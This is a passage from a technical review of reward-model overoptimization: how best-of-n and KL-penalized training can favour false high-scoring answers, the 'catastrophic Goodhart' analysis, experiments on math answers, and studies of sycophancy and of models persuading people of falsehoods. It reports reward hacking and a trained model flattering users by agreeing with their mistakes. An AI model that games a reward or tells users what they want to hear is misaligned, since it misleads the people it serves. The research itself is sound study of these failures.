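At equal KL, reinforcement learning produces a smaller share of true answers than best-of-64 because it favors the highest-scoring answers more strongly. Best-of-64 can multiply an answer's probability by at most 64, while training at β = 2.28 multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 5 by about 2,100. Answers that score above 5 make up about 0.001% of the starting model's answers, 0.06% of best-of-64's, and 4.5% of the trained model's, and most of them are false.

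The relationship between KL divergence and the share of true answers also depends on the selection method. Suppose a developer keeps drawing answers until one scores above some threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that the resulting KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/w), where w is the chance that a single draw passes. In the running example, the share of true answers falls back to the 50% base rate at a threshold of 3, where the KL divergence is about 5.1. Best-of-n returns to 50% at about 4.5, and reinforcement learning at about 3.2. Two models with the same KL divergence can therefore have different shares of true answers, so KL divergence alone doesn't show whether selection has gone too far.

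Researchers often compare selection methods by how much approval they gain per unit of KL, and best-of-n does very well on that measure. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate against a random answer from the starting model is at most n/(n + 1), and in their examples its trade-off between win rate and KL is close to the best possible. But the same scores that pick the answer also decide these wins, so a false answer that scores highly counts as a success. Near-optimal efficiency here means that best-of-n gains a lot of approval for a given KL, whether or not the approved answers are true.

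### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula for the ideal optimum breaks down if the scores have heavy tails, because the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is then infinite for every β above zero, however strong the penalty. In the borderline case, where both groups have exponential tails with scale b, the averages are finite only for β below 1/b. As β approaches 1/b, the odds of a true answer rise by a factor approaching $e^{\delta/b}$, the same ceiling as for best-of-n.

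Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens to the penalty in the heavy-tailed case. Their β is the weight of the penalty, the reciprocal of the β used here, so selection becomes stronger as their β goes to zero. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of the answer and X is the reward model's error.

Their first theorem is that, under heavy tails, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily small. To build such a model, they choose a very high score t and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t. These answers add at least about c points to the average, and the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

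Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is $1/t^3$. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion tries. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above 100,000 to one in 10,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0024 nats. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, adding 10 points to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

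The trained model in this construction behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except that one in 10,000 of its answers gets an extremely high score, which makes its average score very high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart: the proxy rises without limit while true quality is no better than in the base model. The share of true answers stays at the base rate, which is also where best-of-n ended up under power-law tails.

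With light tails, training does much better, provided that the error is independent of quality. Under the ideal reweighting, $e^{\beta U}$ splits into $e^{\beta V}\times e^{\beta X}$, and independence lets the error's factor cancel, so training selects on quality as though the reward model made no errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if quality has no upper bound, average quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

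They find the same division when selection keeps only answers above a threshold. With heavy-tailed error, the average quality of the kept answers falls to the average over all answers as the threshold rises. With independent error whose tail thins out faster than any exponential, the average quality of the kept answers grows without limit.

The favourable case depends on the error in the score being independent of quality, and the running example violates this. Its scores are normal, so neither group has a heavy tail. But if quality is 0.5 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the rest of the score is error, then the error has spread 1 for true answers and 1.2 for false ones. If the error had the same distribution in both groups, the log-odds of truth would rise by βδ, without limit as β grows.

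Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give a counterexample in which quality V is a standard normal variable and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because only their scores contain error. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre answers need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. In either case, quality stops improving at a modest level.

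The heavy-tailed result also has limits. Models with tiny KL divergence are one family of high scorers among many, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for quality to improve. A light-tailed or bounded reward removes the problem, but clipping a reward can create errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in trading shares. A real model has only finitely many possible answers, so its scores can at most resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed.

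They do expect problems in some common set-ups, such as when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty's weight to hold the divergence near a target. Suppose the trained model gives a few answers with huge errors. It can raise its score without exceeding the KL limit by making those errors more extreme, while either making them less often or letting the quality of its other answers fall. When the average score is already large, a drop in quality matters less to it.

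In earlier experiments with OpenAI reward models, true quality fell once the KL divergence had grown large enough, which seems to conflict with the light-tailed theorem. This shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, though they allow that the OpenAI models might have had heavy-tailed errors. The normal formula supports the first explanation to the extent that it shows that a moderate difference in spread is enough to cause such a fall.

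### How real training departs from the ideal

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters using sampled answers and has no direct access to the probability of each answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical implementation applies the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer, and spreads the KL penalty over the answer's tokens, or word fragments. The penalty at each token is the trained model's log-probability minus the starting model's. These differences add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer, so the total penalty is correct on average. Reaching the optimum is harder. Shapira and colleagues note that standard algorithms approximate $\pi_\beta$ only near convergence and with a flexible enough model, and they list limited capacity and limited computing power among the reasons results may differ from their theorems.

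Questions also share one set of parameters and one penalty, and no single β suits them all. At β = 2.4, the share of true answers is at its peak of 64% for a question whose false answers have spread 1.1, but has dropped to just under 50% for the question in the running example. A developer choosing β for a whole training run is therefore averaging over questions at different stages.

Sharing parameters also changes the mix of true and false answers, most clearly when the reward is pass or fail. In the ideal optimum, every answer that passes gets the same factor $e^\beta$, so the mix among passing answers stays as it was in the starting model. As β grows, the share of true answers approaches the checker's precision, as it does under best-of-n. A real network doesn't keep the mix fixed, because a parameter change that makes one accepted answer likelier also makes similar answers likelier.

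Moya and colleagues derive when the false share of accepted answers grows. Let H stand for accepted false answers, G for correct ones and N for rejected ones, and let $\bar{s}$ with the matching subscript be the direction of parameter change that most increases a group's probability (strictly, the gradient of its log-probability). If q is the current false share among accepted answers, it grows exactly when

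$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\|\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The left-hand product is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours false answers over correct ones. The other term is never negative and grows with q, so false answers that are already common tend to become more common. The result assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer, a smooth version of training without sampling noise, and no KL penalty. It describes the direction of training at one moment, which can change later. In the paper's experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell.

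The penalty counteracts this drift, but also useful drift. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that sharing parameters across prompts sometimes made wrong but accepted answers rarer than they would be at the ideal optimum, and sometimes much more common. Under plain gradient descent, the fraction of such answers ranged from 5% to 100% across experimental conditions, and accuracy ranged from 93% to zero. In a setting where sharing had helped, raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 removed the benefit entirely, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had pulled the model back towards its starting mix of accepted answers, which was worse than the mix training would otherwise have reached. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the starting mix is the better of the two.

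*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts from 2025 that did not use the KL penalty. One used rule-based rewards, and the other's developers argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Without the penalty, the length of training and the limits of the algorithm keep a model from always giving its top-scoring answer, but neither gives a developer a number like β to put into the formulas.

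### Other penalties

KL divergence is one way to measure distance from the starting model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of such measures, the f-divergences, which includes KL in both directions and total variation distance. Earlier experiments by other researchers found advantages in some of these.

For every f-divergence penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score and never falls as the score rises. The penalties differ in how steeply the factor grows, but they can't change the chance that an answer with a given score is true. In the running example, that chance is never above 61% when the base rate is 50%, so none of them can raise the share of true answers above 61%.

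The steepness can still make a practical difference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers adding a χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which charges more heavily for large increases in an answer's probability, to the usual KL term. The factor w for an answer then satisfies

$$\log w + w = \beta r - \zeta,$$

where ζ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper combines two kinds of score, simplified here to one.) For high scores, w grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the running example the share of true answers stays above 50% until β is well over 100, compared with 2.27 under KL alone. It does fall eventually, because as β rises the weight still shifts to ever higher scores, where false answers predominate. A developer gets a much wider safe range for β, and the same limit at the end of it.

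How much a stronger penalty improves safety also depends on the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the trade-off for reinforcement learning in general. Weakening the penalty lets the trained system exploit errors in the reward, while keeping it strong leads to near-optimal results only if the reference system or the reward was good to begin with. If the starting model answers a question correctly one time in ten, a model kept close to it will be wrong about nine times in ten.

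Some authors go beyond the KL penalty and propose changing the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, since training under it still maximises the same flawed score over a smaller set of models, and recommends correcting the score before training starts. Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Their correction needs a way to detect this agreement, which neither the score nor the distance from the starting model provides.

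## Experiments with reward models on questions with known answers

Researchers can test the theory on questions whose answers a computer can check. They use a reward model to score thousands of answers to the same question and a checker to label each one true or false. They can then simulate batches of n answers and measure how often the highest-scoring answer is true as n changes.

### Early signs of a downturn

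Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K word problems. They trained a verifier model to estimate whether a solution was correct, then drew many solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier rated highest. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions but fell beyond a certain point. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a wider search is more likely to find. Because the verifier learned from labels of correctness, an imperfect score is enough to cause a decline, even if people don't prefer persuasive falsehoods.

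Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the same effect in reward models trained on preferences. They selected more and more strongly for a high score from a smaller reward model and measured quality with a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. Past some point the smaller model's score kept rising while quality fell, which they called overoptimization. Their curves measure how far the smaller model's scores depart from the larger one's, so a true answer that the larger model scores low counts as a failure.

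Later work specified when this general warning applies. Kwa and colleagues proved a result that narrowed the cause to errors that are heavy-tailed or depend on quality. Yano and colleagues tested much larger batches than the 32 answers Gui and colleagues used, and provided the most detailed evidence so far on edges, spreads and accuracy together.

### Ten thousand answers to each problem

The 10,000 answers for each of the 2,878 pairs come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The problems are from GSM8K, MATH, MiniF2F (olympiad-level mathematics in formal notation) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Yano and colleagues scored these answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Four are from the Skywork series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is RAMO. Yano and colleagues estimated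 accuracy at a given n by drawing n answers from the pool, keeping the highest-scoring one, and averaging over 1,000 repetitions.

True answers had the higher mean score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of all cases, true answers had the higher mean and false answers had the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls in these cases. By subtraction, true answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread in 18.1% of cases, false answers had both in 9.7%, and false answers had the higher mean but true answers had the larger spread in 1.4%.

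So premise 1 of the argument, that true answers have an edge, fails in about one case in nine. In those cases, selecting on normally distributed scores would do harm from the second draw onwards.

True answers had an edge of at least 2 points in 54.6% of cases, and false answers had one in only 1.4%. A 2-point edge is hard to interpret, though, because the reward models use different scales. In the data that Yano and colleagues summarise, spreads run from about 0.6 to 1.6 points for the Allen Institute's model and from about 4.7 to 8.6 for Skywork's Llama-based one.

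The 70.8% may also be somewhat too high. On a hard problem, only a handful of the 10,000 answers may be true, and a standard deviation computed from so few scores is noisy and tends to be too low. That would make the false answers look more spread out by comparison.

Yano and colleagues report means, variances and skewness for three pairings of a problem set and a generating model. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the longer tail is on the low side. The next table shows results for two of the six reward models, with variances converted to spreads and n* calculated from the formula for normal scores.

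| Answers | Reward model | Edge δ | σ_T | σ_F | Skewness, true | Skewness, false | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | −1.1 | −0.97 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | Skywork 1.7B | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.30 | −0.98 | −0.77 | 280 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | 1.1 | 1.41 | 2.07 | −1.6 | −1.3 | 4 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | Skywork 1.7B | 2.7 | 1.92 | 2.85 | −1.0 | −0.80 | 72 |
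| MATH, Pythia-12B | RAMO | 1.9 | 1.92 | 2.63 | −0.38 | −0.41 | 38 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | Skywork 1.7B | 3.3 | 3.10 | 3.32 | −0.13 | 0.24 | over 10⁴⁸ |

True answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of six reward models and three pairings, and false answers had the larger spread in 16. The two exceptions both involve Skywork's 4B model on MATH.

The edges here are much larger than "slightly more persuasive" suggests. They are at least about 0.8 true-answer spreads in all 18 combinations, compared with 0.5 in the running example, and reach 2.6 for Skywork's 8B Qwen-based model on GSM8K. These reward models are fairly good at telling right mathematics from wrong, so the test favors selecting the most-approved answer. If judges could barely tell true answers from false ones, a given difference in spread would become a problem at much smaller n.

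### Accuracy rises overall and collapses in a subset

The appendix to the same paper gives accuracy for four of the reward models, both on all the problems and on a subset where selection did harm.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 1,024 | All, n = 8,192 | Subset, n = 32 | Subset, n = 1,024 | Subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
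| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 36.5% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Across all problems, accuracy was still rising slowly at n = 8,192 for all of these models. With Skywork 1.7B, 256 times as many draws raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and the last doubling added 0.2. A perfect checker would have done far better. Yano and colleagues found that the gap between reward-model selection and perfect selection often widened as n grew.

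In the subset, accuracy with Skywork 1.7B was nearly flat up to about a thousand draws and then dropped from 15.1% to 3.7%. This drop is compatible with the overall trend because the overall figure averages the subset with the other cases. If the subset made up a fifth of the cases, for example, accuracy on the rest would have risen by about 9 points between n = 32 and n = 8,192.

How serious the collapse is depends on how Yano and colleagues chose the cases in the subset. They describe it only as the data "where reward hacking occurs", in contrast to data where accuracy keeps rising. They give no rule for membership and don't report the subset's size. From this description, they seem to have sorted cases by how the accuracy curve turned out. If so, a fall within the subset is expected and can't show how common such falls are.

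The pool for each case has only 10,000 answers, so a batch of 8,192, drawn without replacement, contains the pool's top-scoring answer 82% of the time. If that answer is false, best-of-8,192 returns a true answer at most 18% of the time. Accuracy at n = 8,192 is below 18% in all four subsets, as it would be if each subset held exactly those cases whose top-scoring answer was false. This is a further reason to suspect that they do, though it doesn't prove it. In such a subset, accuracy must reach zero at n = 10,000 whatever the shape of the tails, because it takes only one false answer per pool that happens to score highest.

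The overall figures don't have this problem. They are also easy to interpret at the largest n, where the outcome for most pools depends on the top few answers. With Skywork 1.7B, the most-approved answers out of thousands were false more than 60% of the time. Selection helped on average, but the user would still usually get a wrong answer. Base rates of true answers were often low because the problems were hard for the models that generated the answers.

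### Why most cases fit the dangerous pattern and accuracy still rises

If scores are normally distributed, accuracy falls to zero as n grows in any case where true answers score higher on average but false answers have the larger spread. If accuracy had reached zero in all of the 70.8% of cases by n = 8,192, average accuracy could not have exceeded 29%. It was between 34% and 39% for the four models above, so accuracy had not reached zero in some of those cases.

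Part of the explanation is that the pattern determines only the eventual outcome, and the turnover can come very late. With Skywork 1.7B on Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, the spread is 3.10 for true answers and 3.32 for false ones, but n* is above 10⁴⁸, which no experiment will reach. RAMO's turnover points in the table are between 4 and 38, and Yano and colleagues say that selection does harm particularly often with RAMO. So the normal formula seems to rank the reward models sensibly.

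It is much worse at predicting when the turn comes. For the Allen Institute's model, the same calculation gives n* of about 18 on GSM8K and 13 on MATH with Llama-3-8B's answers, yet accuracy over all problems was still rising slowly at 8,192. The formula is known to put the crossing too early, but the error in the running example, a factor of nearly ten, is too small to explain this gap. The other pairings in the data may have much later turnover points, and the shape of the scores may also matter.

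The scores of false answers had negative skewness in 12 of the 18 combinations. In these cases, low scores widen the spread but are not the highest in large batches, so the highest scores grow more slowly with n than the normal formula predicts.

The effect can be very large. Suppose both groups in the running example have scores that follow a skewed version of the bell curve, with skewness −0.8 and the same means and spreads as before. The score 2.5 spreads above the mean is still the same for both groups. About one answer in 160 gets that far above its group's mean when scores are normal, but only about one in 74,000 does when they are skewed. The best false answer now needs a batch of tens of thousands to catch up, instead of about 200. A case like this would count towards the 70.8% and would still improve up to n = 8,192.

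The published statistics don't really support a stronger version of this explanation, in which the false answers' extra spread comes from low scores on garbled or abandoned attempts. True answers' scores are also skewed left, and in 15 of the 18 combinations their skewness is lower than that of the false answers. Relative to spread, the skew therefore probably shortens the upper tail of the true answers more than that of the false ones. On Pythia-12B's answers, false scores are skewed slightly right under four of the six reward models, which makes high-scoring false answers more dangerous than their spread suggests. Skewness explains why the downturn can come late, but it doesn't show that false answers are harmless among the highest scores.

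Means, spreads and skewness can't settle whether the highest-scoring answers tend to be true. A more direct check would be to count how many of the hundred highest-scoring answers in each pool of 10,000 are true, and compare that share with the share among the top thousand. Yano and colleagues have the data for this, but report only the ratio of the right tail to the left tail for each group.

Their tests of fit do help show whether the tails are heavy. For the three Qwen-based Skywork models scoring Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, Student's t-distribution, which can have heavy tails, passed the test on the false answers' scores barely more often than the normal curve did (27% against 23%, 21% against 20%, and 9.4% against 8.6%). Skewed curves did far better, so the normal curve fits poorly mostly because the scores are skewed, and there is little sign of heavy tails.

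### When the user has already suggested a wrong answer

Unlike mathematics problems, users' questions often include an opinion. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models then favour answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them. The question sets came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from trivia and from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. In one version, the user adds a tentative guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In another, the user doubts an answer the model has already given and asks whether the model is sure.

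For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For the first group, they gave the model a hidden instruction to support whatever the user believed and never correct it. For the second, the hidden instruction was to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 answers with three open reward models, of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared the two groups' mean scores.

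On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a much larger model did not reduce it.

These are edges for individual prompts, and they favour correction on 60–70% of them. Yano's figure for true answers was 88.9%. The user's stated belief may explain the difference by pulling the scores towards agreement, but the two experiments also used different questions, answers and reward models. Shapira and colleagues don't give a figure for the same questions without the user's guess, so one can't say how much of the 30–40% is due to the guess.

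The two groups of answers may differ in more than whether they agree with the user, because instructions produced them. Shapira and colleagues point out that answers written to support the user may sound more encouraging or confident, and that reward models may score that style higher regardless of agreement. They didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. If style explains part of the gap, the reward models may be less biased towards agreement than the 30–40% suggests. A bias towards that style would still matter to users if agreeing answers also sound encouraging without such instructions.

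Some of the prompts also contain no false belief for the model to correct. One of the listed templates has the user suggest the *correct* answer, so agreeing is not an error, and one of the three example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour. If such prompts count towards the 30–40%, that figure is harder to interpret.

The design also fixes the base rate at one half and gives only 64 answers per group, so its best estimate of the upper tail depends on one or two answers. It can show which group scores higher on average on a prompt, but it provides little information about which group's scores vary more or about the top 1% of answers.

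### Does the edge predict what selection does?

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the mean gap predicts the effect of selection. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher mean score. For each prompt, they drew answers from a different model, this time without the two instructions, and applied best-of-n using the same reward model's scores.

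As n grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user's mistake rose in the group where the gap favoured agreement and fell in the group where it favoured correction, as predicted.

The test measured the gap on answers that one model was instructed to write, then applied selection to answers that another model wrote naturally. This strengthens the test, because a preference that was only an artefact of the first model's style would be unlikely to carry over. But the same reward model scored the answers in both steps, so the result is evidence about what that reward model favours, not about the people whose comparisons trained it.

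The result also matches the theory's prediction for small n, where a gap in means usually determines whether the share rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues report no reversal at larger n, although their theory allows for one. Averages over hundreds of prompts could hide reversals on individual questions, much as overall accuracy rises in Yano's results while some cases get worse.

They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This is harder to interpret, because the mean gap favoured correction on most prompts, and the reward used in training may not have favoured the same answers as the three reward models tested. Average agreement can also rise if a minority of prompts shifts strongly towards agreement while the majority shifts slightly the other way.

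### How heavy the upper tails are

Heavy-tailed scores can make a KL penalty ineffective, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia-1.4B.

They gave the reward models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama-7B-chat. The small model's scores on the random text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text did too, though they were skewed left, like most of Yano's data. Starling's scores on the random text were less clear. They were skewed slightly right and had heavier tails than a normal curve, and one outlier could have been a sign of a heavy tail.

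Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text, since no developer starts training from a model that writes gibberish. But 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000.

The researchers also used a search method that changes a sequence step by step to raise its score. It found sequences that score higher than ordinary text, but Llama would almost never write them. The best one had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. If a trained model gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.026. Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence at about n = 1.7 million, where the gain in score would be vastly greater. These sequences therefore don't provide a way to get high average scores at low KL divergence, although a better search might find one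 that does.

Both this evidence and Yano's tests of fit point to light tails, so the form of the problem that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart looks unlikely for reward models like these. But the reversal in the running example can still happen with light tails. Kwa's measurements also can't show whether false answers vary more than true ones, because they pool all the text without labeling it true or false.

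### What a reward model's scores reveal about people

A reward model's preferences are evidence of people's preferences only to the extent that it was trained on human judgements. Shapira's experiment used three reward models that the researchers chose because they were trained on human comparisons. The link to people is weaker for the other models. Skywork's developers say that people and AI systems curated its preference data together, Starling's developers used feedback from AI, and Cobbe's verifier was trained on whether answers were correct. If one of these models favours a false answer, that doesn't show that a person would.

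Even a reward model trained entirely on human choices may misestimate how much people favor answers that agree with them. The standard formula gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, three of which form such a circle. People prefer c to b 64% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and b to d 98% of the time. Answer b and the fourth answer agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. By the average log-odds of people's choices, the agreeing answers have an advantage of 0.32. The best-fitting reward model gives them a mean score 0.07 *lower* than that of the correcting answers, so a researcher who looked only at the reward model would conclude that people preferred to be corrected.

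That example is extreme, but small errors can matter too. Shapira and colleagues bound how far the reward model's mean gap can fall below people's average log-odds. If every preference between an agreeing and a correcting answer lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the gap can be too low by up to a third of a point, while the edge in the running example is half a point. When true answers are only slightly more persuasive than false ones, a reward model that predicts people's choices quite accurately may still fail to establish which side has the edge.

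The upper tail is even harder to measure. Raters compare the answers that models commonly give, so a reward model is trained on few human judgements of answers as unusual as the best of 10,000, and it scores them by extrapolating from more ordinary text. A false answer may score highest in a large batch because people would find it convincing, or because it has some feature that the reward model overrates but a person would see through at once. The reward model may also underrate a clever falsehood that would convince most people.

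When a developer selects answers with a reward model, a false answer may win because the model mispredicts what people approve of, or because people do approve of it. The user receives a false answer in both cases, but the remedy differs. If the reward model is at fault, more comparisons of high-scoring answers should help. If people approve of the false answers, a more accurate reward model would select those answers more reliably.

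## How large the truth edge is before human judges, and how much answers vary

How often human judges approve of persuasive false answers depends on how large an edge true answers have on average, and on how much approval varies among true answers and among false ones. Several experiments measure something close to the average edge, but there is much less evidence on the variation.

### Most of the edge is what judges already know

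Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a quiz in which persuaders tried to talk quiz takers into particular answers. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 were quiz takers: 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

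A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude, and questions on finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly and how the log-odds changed compared with working alone.

| Persuader | Alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+0.41) | 62.4% (−0.35) |
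| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+0.69) | 55.1% (−0.65) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+0.51) | 57.8% (−0.80) |

Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and its true arguments raised it by 12.2. People working alone already got 70% right, so accuracy could rise by at most 30 points but fall by up to 70. Log-odds, the scale used in the Bradley-Terry formula, account for this difference. On that scale, Claude and the human persuaders moved people about equally far in both directions, while DeepSeek moved them further towards the wrong answer than towards the right one.

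Approval also depends on what a judge believed beforehand. Quiz takers accepted the true answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the false answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that one, a gap of 1.75 in log-odds. Without any persuader, they chose the true answer 70.2% of the time and the false one 29.8% of the time, a gap of 1.71. So Claude's arguments added almost nothing to the truth's advantage, nearly all of which came from what the quiz takers already knew. An edge of 1.75 is three and a half times the 0.5 in the running example, but it was measured on questions that most people can answer unaided.

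### The edge on hard questions

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people get wrong about half the time. In one, participants had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size (day 9, not day 5). Participants answered 30 such questions alone, discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. In most conditions the advisor was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, so the same model argued for both true and false answers.

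Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the participant had first chosen the answer the model argued against and the model's earlier record couldn't affect the comparison. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. That gap is about 0.55 in log-odds, very close to the running example's edge. The estimate is fragile, because the analysis was unplanned and the gap fell to 0.43, narrowly missing statistical significance, when they excluded the 12 conversations in which the model abandoned its position.

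The truth edge depends heavily on how confident people were in their first answer. In the fitted model, participants who were 50% confident switched to a true answer 83% of the time and to a false one 82% of the time. For participants who were 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%. Higher confidence reduced switching much more among people who were right at first than among people who were wrong.

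In log-odds, the edge is about 0.07 among half-confident judges and 0.80 among very confident ones. Nobody has measured the spreads of answers for these judges. If they matched the running example, 1 for true answers and 1.2 for false, the formula for n* from Yano and colleagues would give about 1 for the half-confident judges and about 3,000 for the very confident ones. With half-confident judges, selection would then start to do harm within the first few draws.

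People often consult a model about things they don't know, and raters may know little about the harder questions they judge. Experience may not help them much. When Jones and colleagues gave participants no feedback, a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of them on the next question, and a model that had argued for the right answer four times persuaded 90%. Liu and colleagues saw a little more learning. Over ten questions, Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall reliably.

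It is less clear whether argument itself favours the truth. In the quiz, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive. In one of Jones's experiments, participants who received no feedback and discussed questions on which they held firm opinions moved to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 48%. When the advisor only stated an answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. So for people with firm opinions, a conversation seems to expose weak positions in a way that a bare claim doesn't. The quiz may show no such effect because it included questions on which people had weaker opinions.

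A more skilful persuader may also narrow the gap between true and false answers. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The difference between these two gaps wasn't statistically significant, although Jones and colleagues note a similar pattern in an earlier debate experiment. Human advisors did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected themselves.

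In these experiments, the researchers instructed models to argue for false answers, but a model may argue better for whatever it would say without instructions, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. In a best-of-n batch, the false answers are mistakes the model makes by default. Its arguments for them may be as fluent as its arguments for true answers, so the edge could be smaller than 0.55 or even negative.

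### When raters choose between two written answers

Raters whose choices train a reward model usually compare finished answers without discussing them with the model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from the labels. Other things being equal, raters favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs.

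No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Six points would raise an even chance to 56%, an edge of 0.24. With the running example's spreads, n* would then be about 2. The full edge is probably larger, since truthful answers may also be better in ways the model counts separately, and the fitting method pulls all effects towards zero.

Later evidence weakens the idea that raters reward agreement on every kind of question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-analyses three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Any pull towards false agreement therefore seems to be concentrated in certain kinds of question.

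Sharma and colleagues also compared false answers directly with true ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as that people use only ten percent of their brains, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each misconception, they generated a persuasive paragraph agreeing with it and a paragraph explaining why it is wrong. Five raters without internet access then chose between the two.

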